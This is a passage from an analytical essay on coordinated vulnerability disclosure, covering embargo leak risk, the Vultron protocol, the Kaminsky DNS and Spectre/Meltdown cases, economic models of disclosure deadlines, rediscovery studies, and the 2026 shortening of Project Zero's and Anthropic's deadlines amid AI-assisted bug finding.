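The formula also shows how embargoes grow too large. Adding one party to a group of 100 raises the chance of a leak by only about 0.09 percentage points. Almost any vendor with real customers can argue that including it justifies that risk. A coordinator who judges each request separately could approve hundreds and end up with a group that probably can't keep the secret.

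CERT/CC considers shortening the embargo a more reliable way to protect against leaks than limiting the number of parties, since many vendors may need to be involved. If each party had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking every month, rather than over the whole case, 100 parties would have about a 10% chance of a leak in one month and a 50% chance in seven. But rushing can produce patches that do not work.

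CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* describes mostly mistakes, such as copying the wrong person into an email or talking too much at a conference. Like rain forest puppy, CERT/CC worries that even a vague hint can lead others to the flaw. Once the flaw is public, the embargo is over, and vendors should release whatever advice they have, even if it is unfinished. CERT/CC does not recommend punishing suspected leakers. In 2026, an embargo on a Linux flaw broke within hours.

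### When one vendor finishes early

When two vendors share a vulnerability, Vendor A might have a patch ready in three weeks while Vendor B needs three months. If A publishes as soon as its patch is ready, its customers are safe, but attackers can study the patch and use what they learn against B's customers. If A waits, its own customers stay vulnerable because B is slow. CERT/CC's *Response Pacing and Synchronization* gives both arguments and concludes that there is no single right answer.

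The coordinator can persuade vendor A to wait by reminding it that vendors who repeatedly publish early risk being left out of later cases. CERT/CC compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other once but may do better by cooperating if they expect to play again. Coordinators sometimes don't tell a vendor at all if they doubt that it will keep to the date.

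Something like this happened in 2017 to OpenBSD, a small operating-system project known for its attention to security. Mathy Vanhoef, who had found a flaw in Wi-Fi encryption, reluctantly let OpenBSD release its patch before the embargo ended. He later called that a bad decision, because others could have found the flaw by examining the patch, and said he would notify OpenBSD closer to the end of future embargoes. OpenBSD had not broken any promise, but because it had released this patch early, its users could expect later protection from future flaws.

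This way of keeping order works best on vendors that expect to need advance notice again. It protects much less against outsiders who find the flaw independently, because they have agreed to nothing. It also gives the people who choose the participants considerable power over smaller projects, which are easier to exclude than a company with widely used products.

### Vultron, a protocol for embargoes

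These arrangements rely heavily on email and on people's memory of who agreed to what. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) proposed a formal protocol for CERT/CC that would let different organisations' software track a case in the same way. It treats a case as a set of *state machines*. A state machine lists the conditions something can be in, such as a traffic light being red or green, and the events that move it from one to another.

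Vultron has three state machines. The first tracks what each participant is doing with the report. A vendor receives the report, judges it valid or invalid, accepts it for work or defers it, and eventually closes it. Each participant has its own copy of this state machine, so one vendor can be writing a patch while another is still checking whether the flaw is real.

The second tracks the embargo, which the whole case shares. A case starts without an embargo. Someone proposes one, and the others accept or reject it. While an embargo is active, anyone can propose a new end date, but the old date stands unless the others accept the change. The embargo can end early, but one participant leaving does not end it for the others.

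The third follows six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, users have the fix, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and somebody observes attacks. A vendor can't fix a flaw it does not know about, and users can't install a fix that does not exist, so the first three events have only four possible combinations. Each of the other three may or may not have happened, which gives eight combinations. A case therefore has 4 × 8 = 32 possible states. Householder also ranks the possible orders of events. For example, it is better for a fix to be ready before the public learns of the flaw, and for users to have the fix before an exploit becomes public.

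Householder advises vendors to accept a proposed embargo first and negotiate a longer one afterwards. Suppose the researcher proposes 45 days for the router flaw and the manufacturer wants 90. If the manufacturer rejects her proposal and the talks fail, there is no embargo, and she may publish at once. If it accepts 45 days and then asks for 90, it keeps the 45 days even if she refuses. The embargo rules favour whoever wants the earlier date, because refusing an extension leaves the shorter embargo in place.

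Householder acknowledges that whoever already has the information starts with an advantage. The researcher can decide whom to tell and can withhold the report until the manufacturer agrees to an embargo. If the manufacturer doesn't respond to her proposed embargo in reasonable time, she can treat that as a refusal. Nobody should start a new embargo once the flaw or an exploit is public, or once attacks have begun.

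Vultron does not solve the problem of Vendor A and Vendor B. When an embargo ends, participants may publish but are not required to, and some may still lack a patch.

### Kaminsky's DNS flaw, 2008

Early in 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. When a DNS server needs an address, it sends a question with a random number attached and accepts the first answer that carries the same number. There were only 65,536 possible numbers, so an attacker could send many forged answers and hope that one matched. People already knew this but thought the danger was limited, because if the real answer arrived first, the server stored it, often for hours, and the attacker had to wait before trying again.

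Kaminsky found that an attacker could avoid the wait by asking the server for made-up names, such as 1.example.com and then 2.example.com, each of which started a new race. A forged answer to any of them could also carry false directions for the whole of example.com. The attacker could win within seconds and redirect a bank's customers or a company's email.

This was a horizontal case, because the weakness was in how DNS worked and many vendors had written their own servers. On 31 March, sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters to plan a response. They agreed that servers would also send each question from a randomly chosen port, one of the numbered channels a computer uses for network traffic. An attacker then had to guess the right combination from as many as four billion. Some software, including a server written by the mathematician Daniel J. Bernstein, already did this.

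Microsoft, Cisco and other major vendors released patches together on 8 July, after keeping the flaw secret for 99 days. Because random ports protect against many kinds of forged answer, the patches did not reveal Kaminsky's method. He asked other researchers not to speculate about it in public until he explained it at the Black Hat conference on 6 August, so that operators of DNS servers would have about a month to install the patch.

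Network operators had thirteen days to install the DNS patches before details of the flaw became public. Some researchers suspected that Dan Kaminsky, who had found the flaw, was exaggerating an old problem, and he privately told a few of them how the attack worked, including Thomas Ptacek of the security firm Matasano. On 21 July 2008 Thomas Dullien, a German researcher who disagreed with the request for silence, posted a largely correct guess. Matasano then published an explanation it had prepared in advance. It soon took the post down and apologised, but other people had already copied it. Exploit code was available within two days, and by the end of the month attackers had used the method against an AT&T server in Texas. Apple did not release its patch until 31 July.

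The embargo had served its main purpose by then, since most vendors had a fix ready before the public knew of the flaw. The second period of secrecy was weaker because it depended on the silence of people who had never agreed to it. They had been told that a dangerous flaw existed and roughly where it was, and many of them had the skill to find it. Kaminsky had also shared the method with more people to convince critics, and one of the firms he told confirmed it publicly. He had the most power over the disclosure date, but neither he nor the vendors could enforce it.

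### Spectre and Meltdown, 2017 to 2018

Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting the work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its fast temporary memory. Spectre and Meltdown let an attacker's program read secrets from those traces. Meltdown exposed the operating system's protected memory, mainly on Intel chips, while Spectre affected processors from nearly every major maker.

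Jann Horn of Google Project Zero reported the first of these flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have expired on 30 August, but Google agreed to wait because operating systems needed deep changes. The companies eventually chose 9 January 2018 as the disclosure date. Other researchers, including a group at Graz University of Technology in Austria, found the flaws independently before then.

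The work on Linux helped reveal the secret. Its developers discuss and publish their changes openly, and late in 2017 outsiders noticed them making an unusually large and urgent change to how the system protects its memory. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote in a public message that his company's processors did not have the problem, and mentioned the guessing mechanism involved. The technology site *The Register* reported on an Intel design flaw on 2 January. The companies published the next day, six days earlier than planned.

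Many organisations had heard nothing until then. FreeBSD, another free operating system, learned of Meltdown in late December and released its fix in March, ten weeks after publication. OpenBSD and many smaller cloud companies received no warning, while larger cloud companies had been preparing for months. Even the Linux companies that knew had trouble working together. The Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman later complained that Intel had kept them apart until the last week of December.

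Intel did not tell the US government's computer emergency team either. It explained to Congress that nobody had seen attackers using the flaws. But *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had told some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, which raised the possibility that the Chinese government had learned of the flaws before the US government did. There was no evidence that either company had passed the information on.

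CERT/CC was also left out. Its first advisory told users to replace their processors, which was impractical for almost everyone, and it soon told them to install updates instead. CERT/CC recommends that vendors give coordinators advance notice of major flaws so that they can prepare accurate instructions.

Intel could defend telling only a small group by pointing out that the secret had lasted seven months, far longer than most embargoes. That would have been much less likely if every affected project had been told in June. The defence is weaker for leaving out FreeBSD until December, because one more project adds little risk and FreeBSD's developers had to write their own fix. Some patches were also still unreliable after seven months. On 22 January Intel told customers to stop installing one of its updates because it was making some machines restart unexpectedly.

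Google had the clearest formal power over the disclosure date, since it could have published in August. The chip makers had more power over who was told, and Google told Congress that it had left the decision about informing governments to them. The excluded projects had no influence over the date or over who was told. In 2019 the Linux developers wrote their own procedure for undisclosed hardware flaws. Under it, they promise confidentiality but refuse to sign non-disclosure agreements, and they can bring in other developers whose help they need.

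## Do disclosure deadlines get flaws fixed sooner?

A finder who sets a deadline threatens to publish the flaw if the vendor doesn't fix it by a certain date. Economists have worked out under what conditions this threat should make a vendor faster, and several groups have tried to measure whether it does. Most measured how soon a patch appeared. The harm that attackers do in the meantime is harder to measure, and it can grow even when patches arrive sooner.

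### Why a vendor takes too long

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled a vendor that chooses when to release a patch and a public body, such as CERT/CC, that chooses how long to keep the flaw secret. Fixing a flaw quickly costs the vendor more, but its customers bear most of the losses from break-ins. The vendor bears only some of them, for instance through lost sales, so it tends to patch later than would be best for society as a whole.

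A simplified version shows how much later. Suppose that fixing the router flaw in t days costs the manufacturer k/t, so halving the time doubles the cost. Until the patch arrives, attackers who have found the flaw on their own cost the customers L a day, and the manufacturer bears a share s of that loss. Its own bill is

k/t + sLt

Waiting makes the first part smaller and the second part larger. The bill is lowest when one more day of delay would save exactly as much on the fix as it adds in losses, which happens when k/t² = sL, or

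t = √(k/(sL))

Society as a whole bears all of the losses, so s is 1 and the best time is √(k/L). A manufacturer that bears a quarter of the losses (s = 0.25) takes twice the best time, and one that bears only 1% takes ten times the best time.

Let k be 3.6 million, so that a 60-day fix costs $60,000, and let L be $1,000. The total cost is then lowest at 60 days, when it is $120,000. The manufacturer takes 120 days instead because this cuts its own cost from $75,000 to $60,000, but the delay raises the total cost to $150,000.

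### What a threat to publish changes

Now suppose the researcher announces a deadline, and publishing the flaw would raise losses from $1,000 to $4,000 a day until a patch arrives. The manufacturer would bear a quarter of those losses, or $1,000 a day. Before day 60, delaying the patch another day saves it more than that, so it waits even if the flaw is public. After day 60, delaying saves less than $1,000 a day, so it would rather patch by the deadline than miss it.

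| Deadline | Patch arrives | Days public without a patch | Cost of the fix | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | 0 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | 0 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | 0 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| 30 days | Day 60 | 30 | $60,000 | $150,000 | $210,000 |
| Immediate publication | Day 60 | 60 | $60,000 | $240,000 | $300,000 |

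The 60-day deadline gives the best result, and the researcher never has to carry out her threat. Arora and colleagues likewise conclude that the public body should shorten the period of secrecy to hurry the vendor, and that the vendor will sometimes release the patch just as that period ends.

Shortening the deadline below 60 days doesn't bring the patch forward any further here, and it leaves customers exposed for the extra days to attackers who have read the details. Any deadline under 50 days has a higher total cost than no deadline. Immediate publication halves the time to a patch but doubles the total cost, so it would look successful in a study that recorded only patch dates.

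Real finders do not know k or L, and both vary from flaw to flaw. If the fix were four times as expensive, the best time would be 120 days, and a 60-day deadline would leave customers exposed for two months. A uniform deadline will be too short for some flaws and too long for others. Google's extension for Spectre and Meltdown makes sense on this view.

The simple version also assumes that every patch works. Arora and colleagues let the vendor choose both the quality and the release date of its patch, and found that more time does not always produce a better patch. In their model, customers' ability to protect themselves without a patch, perhaps by switching off a feature, is a reason for a shorter period of secrecy.

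In the example, the threat works only because publication leads to more attacks. Otherwise the manufacturer would ignore the deadline and take its 120 days. This seems at odds with Google Project Zero's view that publishing a small number of unfixed flaws has a neutral short-term effect on what attackers can do. If that view is right, vendors probably hurry to avoid embarrassment, which can reduce their sales without harming their customers. A deadline that worked through embarrassment alone would be ideal, but it would do little to hurry a maker of cheap unbranded routers with no reputation to lose.

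### A common rule about when to publish

Deadlines also restrain finders, which guards against the unilateralist's curse. If ten finders of the same flaw all follow a 90-day rule, they have already settled whether and when to publish, so none of them has to judge whether publishing this particular flaw would do more good than harm.

The same rule also prevents the vendor from blocking publication indefinitely. The vendor can still try to get around the rule by declaring the flaw harmless or saying it will not fix it. Google Project Zero then publishes the details, reasoning that there is no need to keep a bug secret if it does not need fixing. The team says vendors now assess its reports much more carefully.

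This rule is hardest to keep when the deadline expires without a patch. Publishing the flaw may then do nothing for this vendor's customers except expose them to attack, and a finder who judged the case afresh would often wait another month. But a vendor that expected her to wait would have had no reason to hurry. She has to accept a possibly bad result in one case to make her threat believable in the next. That is easier for a team that files thousands of reports than for someone who will report one router flaw in her life.

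The rule also binds only those who accept it. If nine finders promise to wait 90 days and a tenth publishes on the first day, the nine promises no longer keep the flaw secret. Criminals who find the flaw have not agreed to wait. Google allows for this by cutting its deadline to seven days when attackers are already using a flaw.

### Patches after disclosure

The best-known measurements of patch timing use records from the early 2000s. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to estimate how much more likely a vendor was to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public.

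Vendors were 137% more likely to patch after disclosure, or about 2.4 times as likely. If a vendor had a constant 1% chance of patching a secret flaw on any given day, the average wait would be 100 days, and multiplying that chance by 2.4 would cut the wait to about 42. Real chances are not constant, and the study estimated that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), similarly found that disclosure makes a patch almost two and a half times as likely at any given moment.

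Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner than mild ones, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. Vendors took longer to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Arora and colleagues suggested that CERT/CC might communicate better with vendors and that its analysis might help them. If so, a coordinator can speed up a fix without publishing anything.

The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted the group's data for 2001 to 2003 as a simple survival curve, showing the fraction of flaws still unpatched over time. The curve contradicted the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. The result is hard to interpret, though, because nobody assigned these flaws at random to secrecy or publication.

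Severity could explain the contradiction. If finders tend to report the worst flaws privately, and vendors hurry to fix those, then secret flaws will get quick patches even if secrecy has no effect. Arora and colleagues adjusted for severity, so their estimate deserves more weight than the raw curve. But they could not adjust for things that nobody recorded, such as why a finder published. Publication would look less effective than it is if finders published because vendors had stopped answering, and more effective if they published because they had heard that a patch was nearly ready.

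These studies also measure what happens after a flaw becomes public, whereas a deadline is supposed to work before that. CERT/CC had announced its 45-day rule in October 2000, so many vendors with secret flaws were already under some pressure. If that pressure worked, comparing public flaws with secret ones would understate the combined effect of publication and the threat of it. Disclosure probably did make vendors fix flaws faster in those years. It is much less clear how much of this would apply to a large vendor today with a full-time security response team.

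### Fixes within the deadline

Google Project Zero's own figures give more direct evidence about deadlines. As of July 2025, vendors had fixed the flaw within the deadline, including any extension, in 95.5% of 2,131 reports. The count covers only reports marked as new or fixed, so a flaw that a vendor refused to fix does not lower the percentage.

Project Zero has no comparison group of similar flaws that it reported without a deadline. The team compares its record with the years when vendors chose the date, and describes two improvements. One vendor responded 40% faster to reports about the same product over a seven-year period, and another doubled the regularity of its security updates. Google picked these examples and does not name the vendors. Large vendors were also expanding their security teams during those years, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

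More recent figures are a little worse. Project Zero's public table of reports shows that by 3 November 2026, the deadline had passed for 46 of the flaws the team had reported that year. Vendors had closed 37 of these reports within 90 days and three more within 101 days, while six remained open. Five of the six were in products made by Google, which runs Project Zero. The sample is small, and a report may be marked "closed" because the vendor decided not to fix the flaw.

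The table also has a column for the first date on which a user's device is known to have received the fix. That date is unknown for about four-fifths of the year's closed reports, so a flaw can count as fixed on time even when nobody outside the vendor can tell when the first customer was protected.

Vendors that respond quickly to Project Zero may also respond more slowly to others. Google Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline. Suppose a vendor can fix ten flaws a month and has twenty waiting. Fixing the ones Google reported first improves Google's statistics but doesn't increase the number of flaws fixed, and it may delay the fix for a more serious flaw reported by a student. Project Zero wants more finders to set deadlines, so that vendors will have to rank flaws by their impact and invest in fixing all of them. If everyone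 sets the same deadline, no report gets priority for having one. Any improvement must then come from vendors hiring more engineers or working more efficiently, and we can't tell from the 95.5% figure whether they have.

### Attacks after disclosure

A faster patch may not make up for the extra losses that immediate publication can cause. Suppose that it brings a patch forward by 29 days, from day 90 to day 61. Customers lose less overall only if publication raises their daily losses by less than about 48%, since 61 days of losses at that higher rate would equal 90 days at the old one. Studies of attacks suggest that the increase can be much larger, though none of them measures losses directly.

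A 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş used data from 11 million Windows computers running Symantec's security software. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) explains the method. They started with flaws that were already public, identified the malicious files that Symantec's antivirus software had linked to each one, and searched the records of past downloads for those files. If a file had reached a computer before the flaw became public, attackers must have been using the flaw while it was still secret.

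Bilge and Dumitraş found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously connected with zero-day attacks. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and the longest lasted two and a half years. Fifteen of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of different malicious files exploiting these flaws rose by between 183 and 85,000 a day. They describe this as an increase in attacks by a factor of up to 100,000.

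That factor is large partly because the starting point was close to zero. It counts distinct files, and attackers often repackage the same exploit to get past antivirus software, although Bilge and Dumitraş doubt that this explains the whole rise. The rise followed disclosure of any kind, including disclosure with a patch, so it does not show what happens when a deadline expires without one. Attackers also already had working exploits for all 18 flaws, which is not true of most flaws that an honest finder reports.

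In the same data, among the other flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that attackers later used, 42% appeared in attacks within 30 days. Project Zero's rule of publishing details 30 days after a fix would have released them too late to help those attackers start. They must have worked from the vendor's advisory, the patch or someone else's publication.

Patches can attract attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attacks on honeypots, decoy computers set up to observe break-in attempts. Attacks on a previously unknown flaw jumped when the vendor patched it and then gradually declined, while attacks on an already public flaw fell after the patch. So even a well-run coordinated disclosure exposes people who are slow to install the patch, and only the extra attacks before the patch count against publishing a flaw early.

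Publishing working exploit code before a patch looks worse than publishing a description of the flaw. The security company Kenna and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 exploited flaws and concluded that early exploit code helps criminals and does not make companies feel more urgency to fix the problem (press release, TMCnet 2020). The second claim seems to contradict Arora's results. However, the analysis covered only flaws that attackers went on to exploit, which leaves out any that vendors fixed before an attack could happen. Kenna also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells products that tell companies which flaws to fix first.

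Google Project Zero says attackers reuse the flaws it publishes when a vendor misses the deadline about as often as those it publishes after a patch, but it gives no figures.

### Is it worth finding flaws at all?

Eric Rescorla, who helped write internet encryption standards, raised a more basic doubt in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). He compared two possible histories of the same flaw. In one, an honest finder reports it, the vendor releases a patch, and attackers use what they learn from the announcement against people who haven't installed it, causing damage C_pub. In the other, no honest person finds the flaw. With probability p, an attacker finds it later and uses it secretly, causing damage C_priv. Eventually somebody notices, the vendor releases a patch, and the public attacks follow as before.

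Reporting the flaw is certain to bring on the public attacks, while leaving it alone brings on both kinds with probability p. Reporting therefore reduces harm only if

C_pub < p × (C_priv + C_pub)

The secret attacks would have to cost more than nine times as much as the public ones if p is 10%, but only more than the public ones if p is 50%. The argument applies even to a perfectly coordinated disclosure, in which the vendor cooperates and a patch is ready on the day of disclosure.

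Rescorla thought p was probably small, because software contains so many flaws that two people will seldom find the same one. Finding flaws might still be worthwhile if it gradually left fewer to find. He used a US government database to check whether people found fewer flaws in a product as it aged, and could not rule out that the rate of discovery stayed constant. If it did, an attacker whose flaw was patched could look for another.

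When data are patchy, failing to detect a decline is weak evidence that there wasn't one. Andy Ozment challenged both parts of the argument the same year. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), he pointed to Microsoft bulletins that credited several independent finders with the same flaw, which suggested that p was too large to ignore. He also studied OpenBSD, where he could trace when each flaw entered the code, and found evidence that the supply of flaws was shrinking.

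Ozment and Stuart Schechter followed this up in *Milk or Wine* (2006), which covered seven and a half years of OpenBSD's history. Reports of flaws in the system's oldest code became less frequent, as Ozment had expected. But the decline was slow, and half of those flaws survived at least 2.6 years after the study's starting point. OpenBSD's developers are also unusually careful, and much of their code had not changed. A web browser that adds features every month may gain new flaws as fast as people remove old ones.

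*Milk or Wine* weakens Rescorla's claim about the supply of flaws but does not settle whether a typical disclosure does more good than harm. A later model, in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, reaches a condition much like his. In this model, a vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update, and users decide whether installing it is worth the trouble. Disclosure can be the best policy only if attackers can easily search for unknown flaws. When searching is hard, an update may show them a flaw they would not otherwise have found.

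Bilge and Dumitraş's figures can support either side. Public attacks were far more numerous than secret ones, which supports Rescorla's argument. But the secret attacks typically lasted for months, against people who had no patch to install, and one of the 18 flaws was used in Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. A single attack like that may do more harm than infecting thousands of home computers. Rescorla's inequality depends on how much harm each kind of attack does and on p, the chance that somebody else will find the same flaw.

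## How long can a flaw be kept secret?

An embargo hides a flaw from people who would otherwise learn of it from the announcement, but it cannot stop an attacker from finding it independently, which is called *rediscovery*. A vendor can spend three months on a patch at little risk to its customers if rediscovery is rare, but if it is common, they may be under attack during that time without warning.

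Secrecy can also protect users during the *patch gap*, the time between the release of a patch and its installation. Before that, a phone maker has to pass on a chip maker's fix, and Willis calls this wait the "upstream patch gap". Finders often withhold technical details during these delays, but this helps only until attackers work out the details from the patch.

### Two estimates from 2017

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) analyzes a private collection of more than 200 exploits for zero-day flaws, which the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, had permission to examine. The collection covered 2002 to 2016, and the public still did not know about more than half of the flaws. Ablon and Bogart estimated that other people find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years, though a quarter lasted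 no more than a year and a half.

CyberScoop reported RAND's figures for other periods as 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over 14 years. A steady rate of 5.7% a year would give about 1.4% and 56%, so converting the yearly figure to other periods is risky.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead searched the records of more than 2,600 flaws in software such as the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system for flaws that two different parties had reported. They found duplicate reports for 12.7% of the flaws, with rates from 10.8% in Chrome to 21.9% in Android. Earlier studies had found rates between 1% and 9%, including just under 8% for the Microsoft bulletins that Ozment examined.

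Herr and colleagues first estimated a higher rediscovery rate of 15% to 20% within a year, according to Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017). They lowered it after critics prompted them to recheck the data. Chrome's database had labelled some reports as duplicates when Google's automatic testing system generated them or when the same person reported a flaw twice.

The two studies differ mainly because they measured different kinds of overlap. Ablon and Bogart measured how often flaws in a private collection became public. Specialists had found those flaws and built working exploits for them, and other people may not have been looking in the same places. Herr and colleagues studied popular products that many people search at once, often for the same bounties. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure,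 partly because nobody can report a flaw as new once the vendor has fixed it.

Neither figure measures Rescorla's p, the chance that an attacker will find a flaw that an honest person has found. An attacker who uses a flaw quietly files no duplicate report and discloses nothing, so both studies would miss the cases that matter most. The figures could also be too high, because bounty hunters may find the same flaws as each other much more often than they find the same flaws as attackers. The studies give a rough idea of how often people found the same flaws before AI tools could search for them.

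### The risk of waiting

Suppose attackers have a chance *a* of finding a particular flaw within a year, and that they are equally likely to find it at any time. The chance that they find it within *d* days is then

1 − (1 − a)^(d/365)

| Chance of discovery in a year | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 4% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 11% | 16% |
| 90% | 17% | 32% | 43% |

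These yearly rates are illustrative, though the first is close to the rate of duplicate reports that Herr and colleagues found. At that rate, a 90-day embargo has a 4% risk of failing, which most vendors would accept to get a well-tested patch. At 90% a year, the risk is more than 40%. Shortening the embargo to 30 days lowers the risk by 26 percentage points at the higher rate, but by less than three at the lower one.

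A shorter embargo lowers the chance that attackers learn of a flaw before it is patched only if the patch also arrives sooner. If the vendor needs 90 days regardless, attackers have a 43% chance of finding the flaw before the patch if it is kept secret, but publishing on day 30 guarantees that they can read about it.

In the router example from the previous section, attackers cost customers $1,000 a day while the flaw was secret, and the best day to release the patch was day 60. If more rediscovery raised that cost to $4,000 a day, the best day would be day 30, because √(3,600,000/4,000) = 30. Cheaper repairs would also make the best day earlier, so AI tools that help to write patches strengthen the case for a short deadline.

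### Crowded searches and fast exploits

In April 2026, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, reported that an online shop's software let anyone complete a purchase for zero dollars. The vendor replied that he was the eleventh person to report the flaw in six weeks. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, someone who sorts incoming reports told Anand that once one person finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports now routinely arrive within days.

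At least eleven real finders reported this flaw to the vendor, compared with the ten hypothetical finders in the unilateralist's curse. Anand asked how many others had found it and kept quiet, but nobody can tell from the reports the vendor received.

Later that month a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which it had found with a one-hour AI scan. A 732-byte script gave an attacker full control of almost any Linux version released since 2017. Iranian attackers were using the flaw within days.

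About a week after Copy Fail, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim was ready to disclose another Linux flaw, Dirty Frag. He agreed a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute Linux so they could prepare patches together. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

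CERT/CC's advice to keep embargoes small would not have helped here. The advice is based on a calculation of the risk that people who know the secret will leak it, and outsiders broke this embargo without any leak. Copy Fail may have sent many people to search similar parts of the kernel at the same time, which would have made Dirty Frag easier to rediscover than a typical flaw.

Anand also tested how quickly he could turn a patch into an attack. He downloaded the changes that repaired flaws in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, and had a working exploit after 30 minutes with a language model. Ablon and Bogart found that developing a fully functioning exploit took a median of 22 days once someone had found an exploitable flaw. The comparison is loose, because Anand started from a patch that pointed to the mistake, and his example is a single success by an experienced researcher.

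Silvanovich (2026), writing for Google Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure*, treats the time from patch to exploit as zero. She calls this a reasonable but imperfect model of what attackers can do. If it is even roughly right, withholding the details after a patch is released does little to protect users who haven't installed it.

The evidence that rediscovery has risen consists mostly of individual cases. The AI company Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws, reports more rediscovery as models improve but gives no rate. Garrity describes one example in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, an OpenSSL flaw that another finder, AISLE, had discovered and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. He also noticed several flaws whose patches seemed to predate Anthropic's reports. Rediscovery has very likely increased, because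 many people now use similar models to search the same code. But nobody in these accounts has measured whether a typical flaw's yearly chance of rediscovery is nearer 20% or 90%, and the best disclosure deadline depends heavily on that number.

### Two new sets of deadlines

Project Zero announced shorter deadlines for vendors on 13 November 2026, and Anthropic did the same three days later in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

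| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| New deadline | 90 days at once, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for others |
| Details after a patch | Published at the deadline | Full technical details usually 30 days after the patch |
| Extra time | Rare exceptions, as for Spectre and Meltdown | 14 days on request if the vendor is making progress, or an agreed timetable for hard cases |
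| Flaws already under attack | Google's separate policy | 7 days |

Project Zero's new rule, "Full 90", differs from its old 90-day deadline. Under the old rule, described in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor that released a patch on day 47 could expect the details to come out on day 77, and one that released it on day 83 could expect them on day 113. Both sets of details now come out on day 90, so the first vendor gets 13 more days of secrecy and the second gets 23 fewer. From January 2028, the details of both flaws would come out on day 30, before either vendor had a patch.

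Silvanovich gives two main reasons. The first is that rediscovery and fast exploits have made an unfixed flaw more dangerous, and a pause after the patch can give users a false sense of secrecy. The second is that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it cannot keep negotiating with each vendor over whether a flaw counts as fixed. Under the new rule the team will still record whether a fix exists, but this won't change the disclosure date. It has abolished the 14-day grace period, also to avoid such negotiations, although that period covered most of the flaws that missed the original deadline.

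Vendors persuaded Project Zero not to move straight to a 30-day deadline. Some feared that attackers would get details of unfixed flaws while companies were still improving their repair processes. Others warned that engineers would fix flaws reported by Project Zero before worse ones reported by others, or that companies that could not meet the deadline would stop trying. The published schedule gives vendors time to hire people and change how they release updates, while keeping the threat of publication in place.

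Anthropic makes a similar argument. Its old policy assumed that people fixed flaws at human speed and seldom found the same ones, and Anthropic thinks neither assumption still holds. It will also contact an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30. It expects some repairs to take longer, such as those to critical infrastructure or a technical standard, and will agree a timetable with the vendor for these. The new deadlines don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, a free service that checks open-source code. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic did not say what deadline applies to those findings.

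OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), which set out the company's policy for flaws in other people's software, instead left the timetable open by default. OpenAI expected its models to find more complex bugs, which could take maintainers longer to repair. More capable AI can therefore be a reason for either a shorter or a longer deadline, depending on whether it speeds up attackers more than it complicates repairs.

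AI may also have made it more dangerous to publish an unfixed flaw. Google Project Zero earlier defended its deadlines by arguing that publication did little short-term harm, because the team published few unfixed flaws and attackers needed a lot of work to turn each report into an attack. Both parts of this defence weaken if the team finds many more flaws and language models do much of the attackers' work. Silvanovich accepts that delaying publication still has short-term benefits. The 30-day rule is a good bet if vendors speed up by 2028, but if they don't, it could leave many more users exposed than the 90-day rule did.

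### Should severe flaws have a shorter deadline?

Anthropic gives vendors less time for severe flaws, while Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Infosecurity Magazine noted this disagreement when it compared the two policies.

Her point about discovery is plausible, though attackers surely spend more effort looking for flaws that would give them control of a machine. But her point does not settle the question, because the expected harm from waiting is the chance of discovery multiplied by the damage. If two flaws are equally easy to find, each day of delay adds more expected harm for the worse one, which favours Anthropic's approach. However, publishing a severe flaw without a patch is also more harmful than publishing a minor one, so Anthropic's shortest deadline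 applies where a missed deadline would do the most damage.

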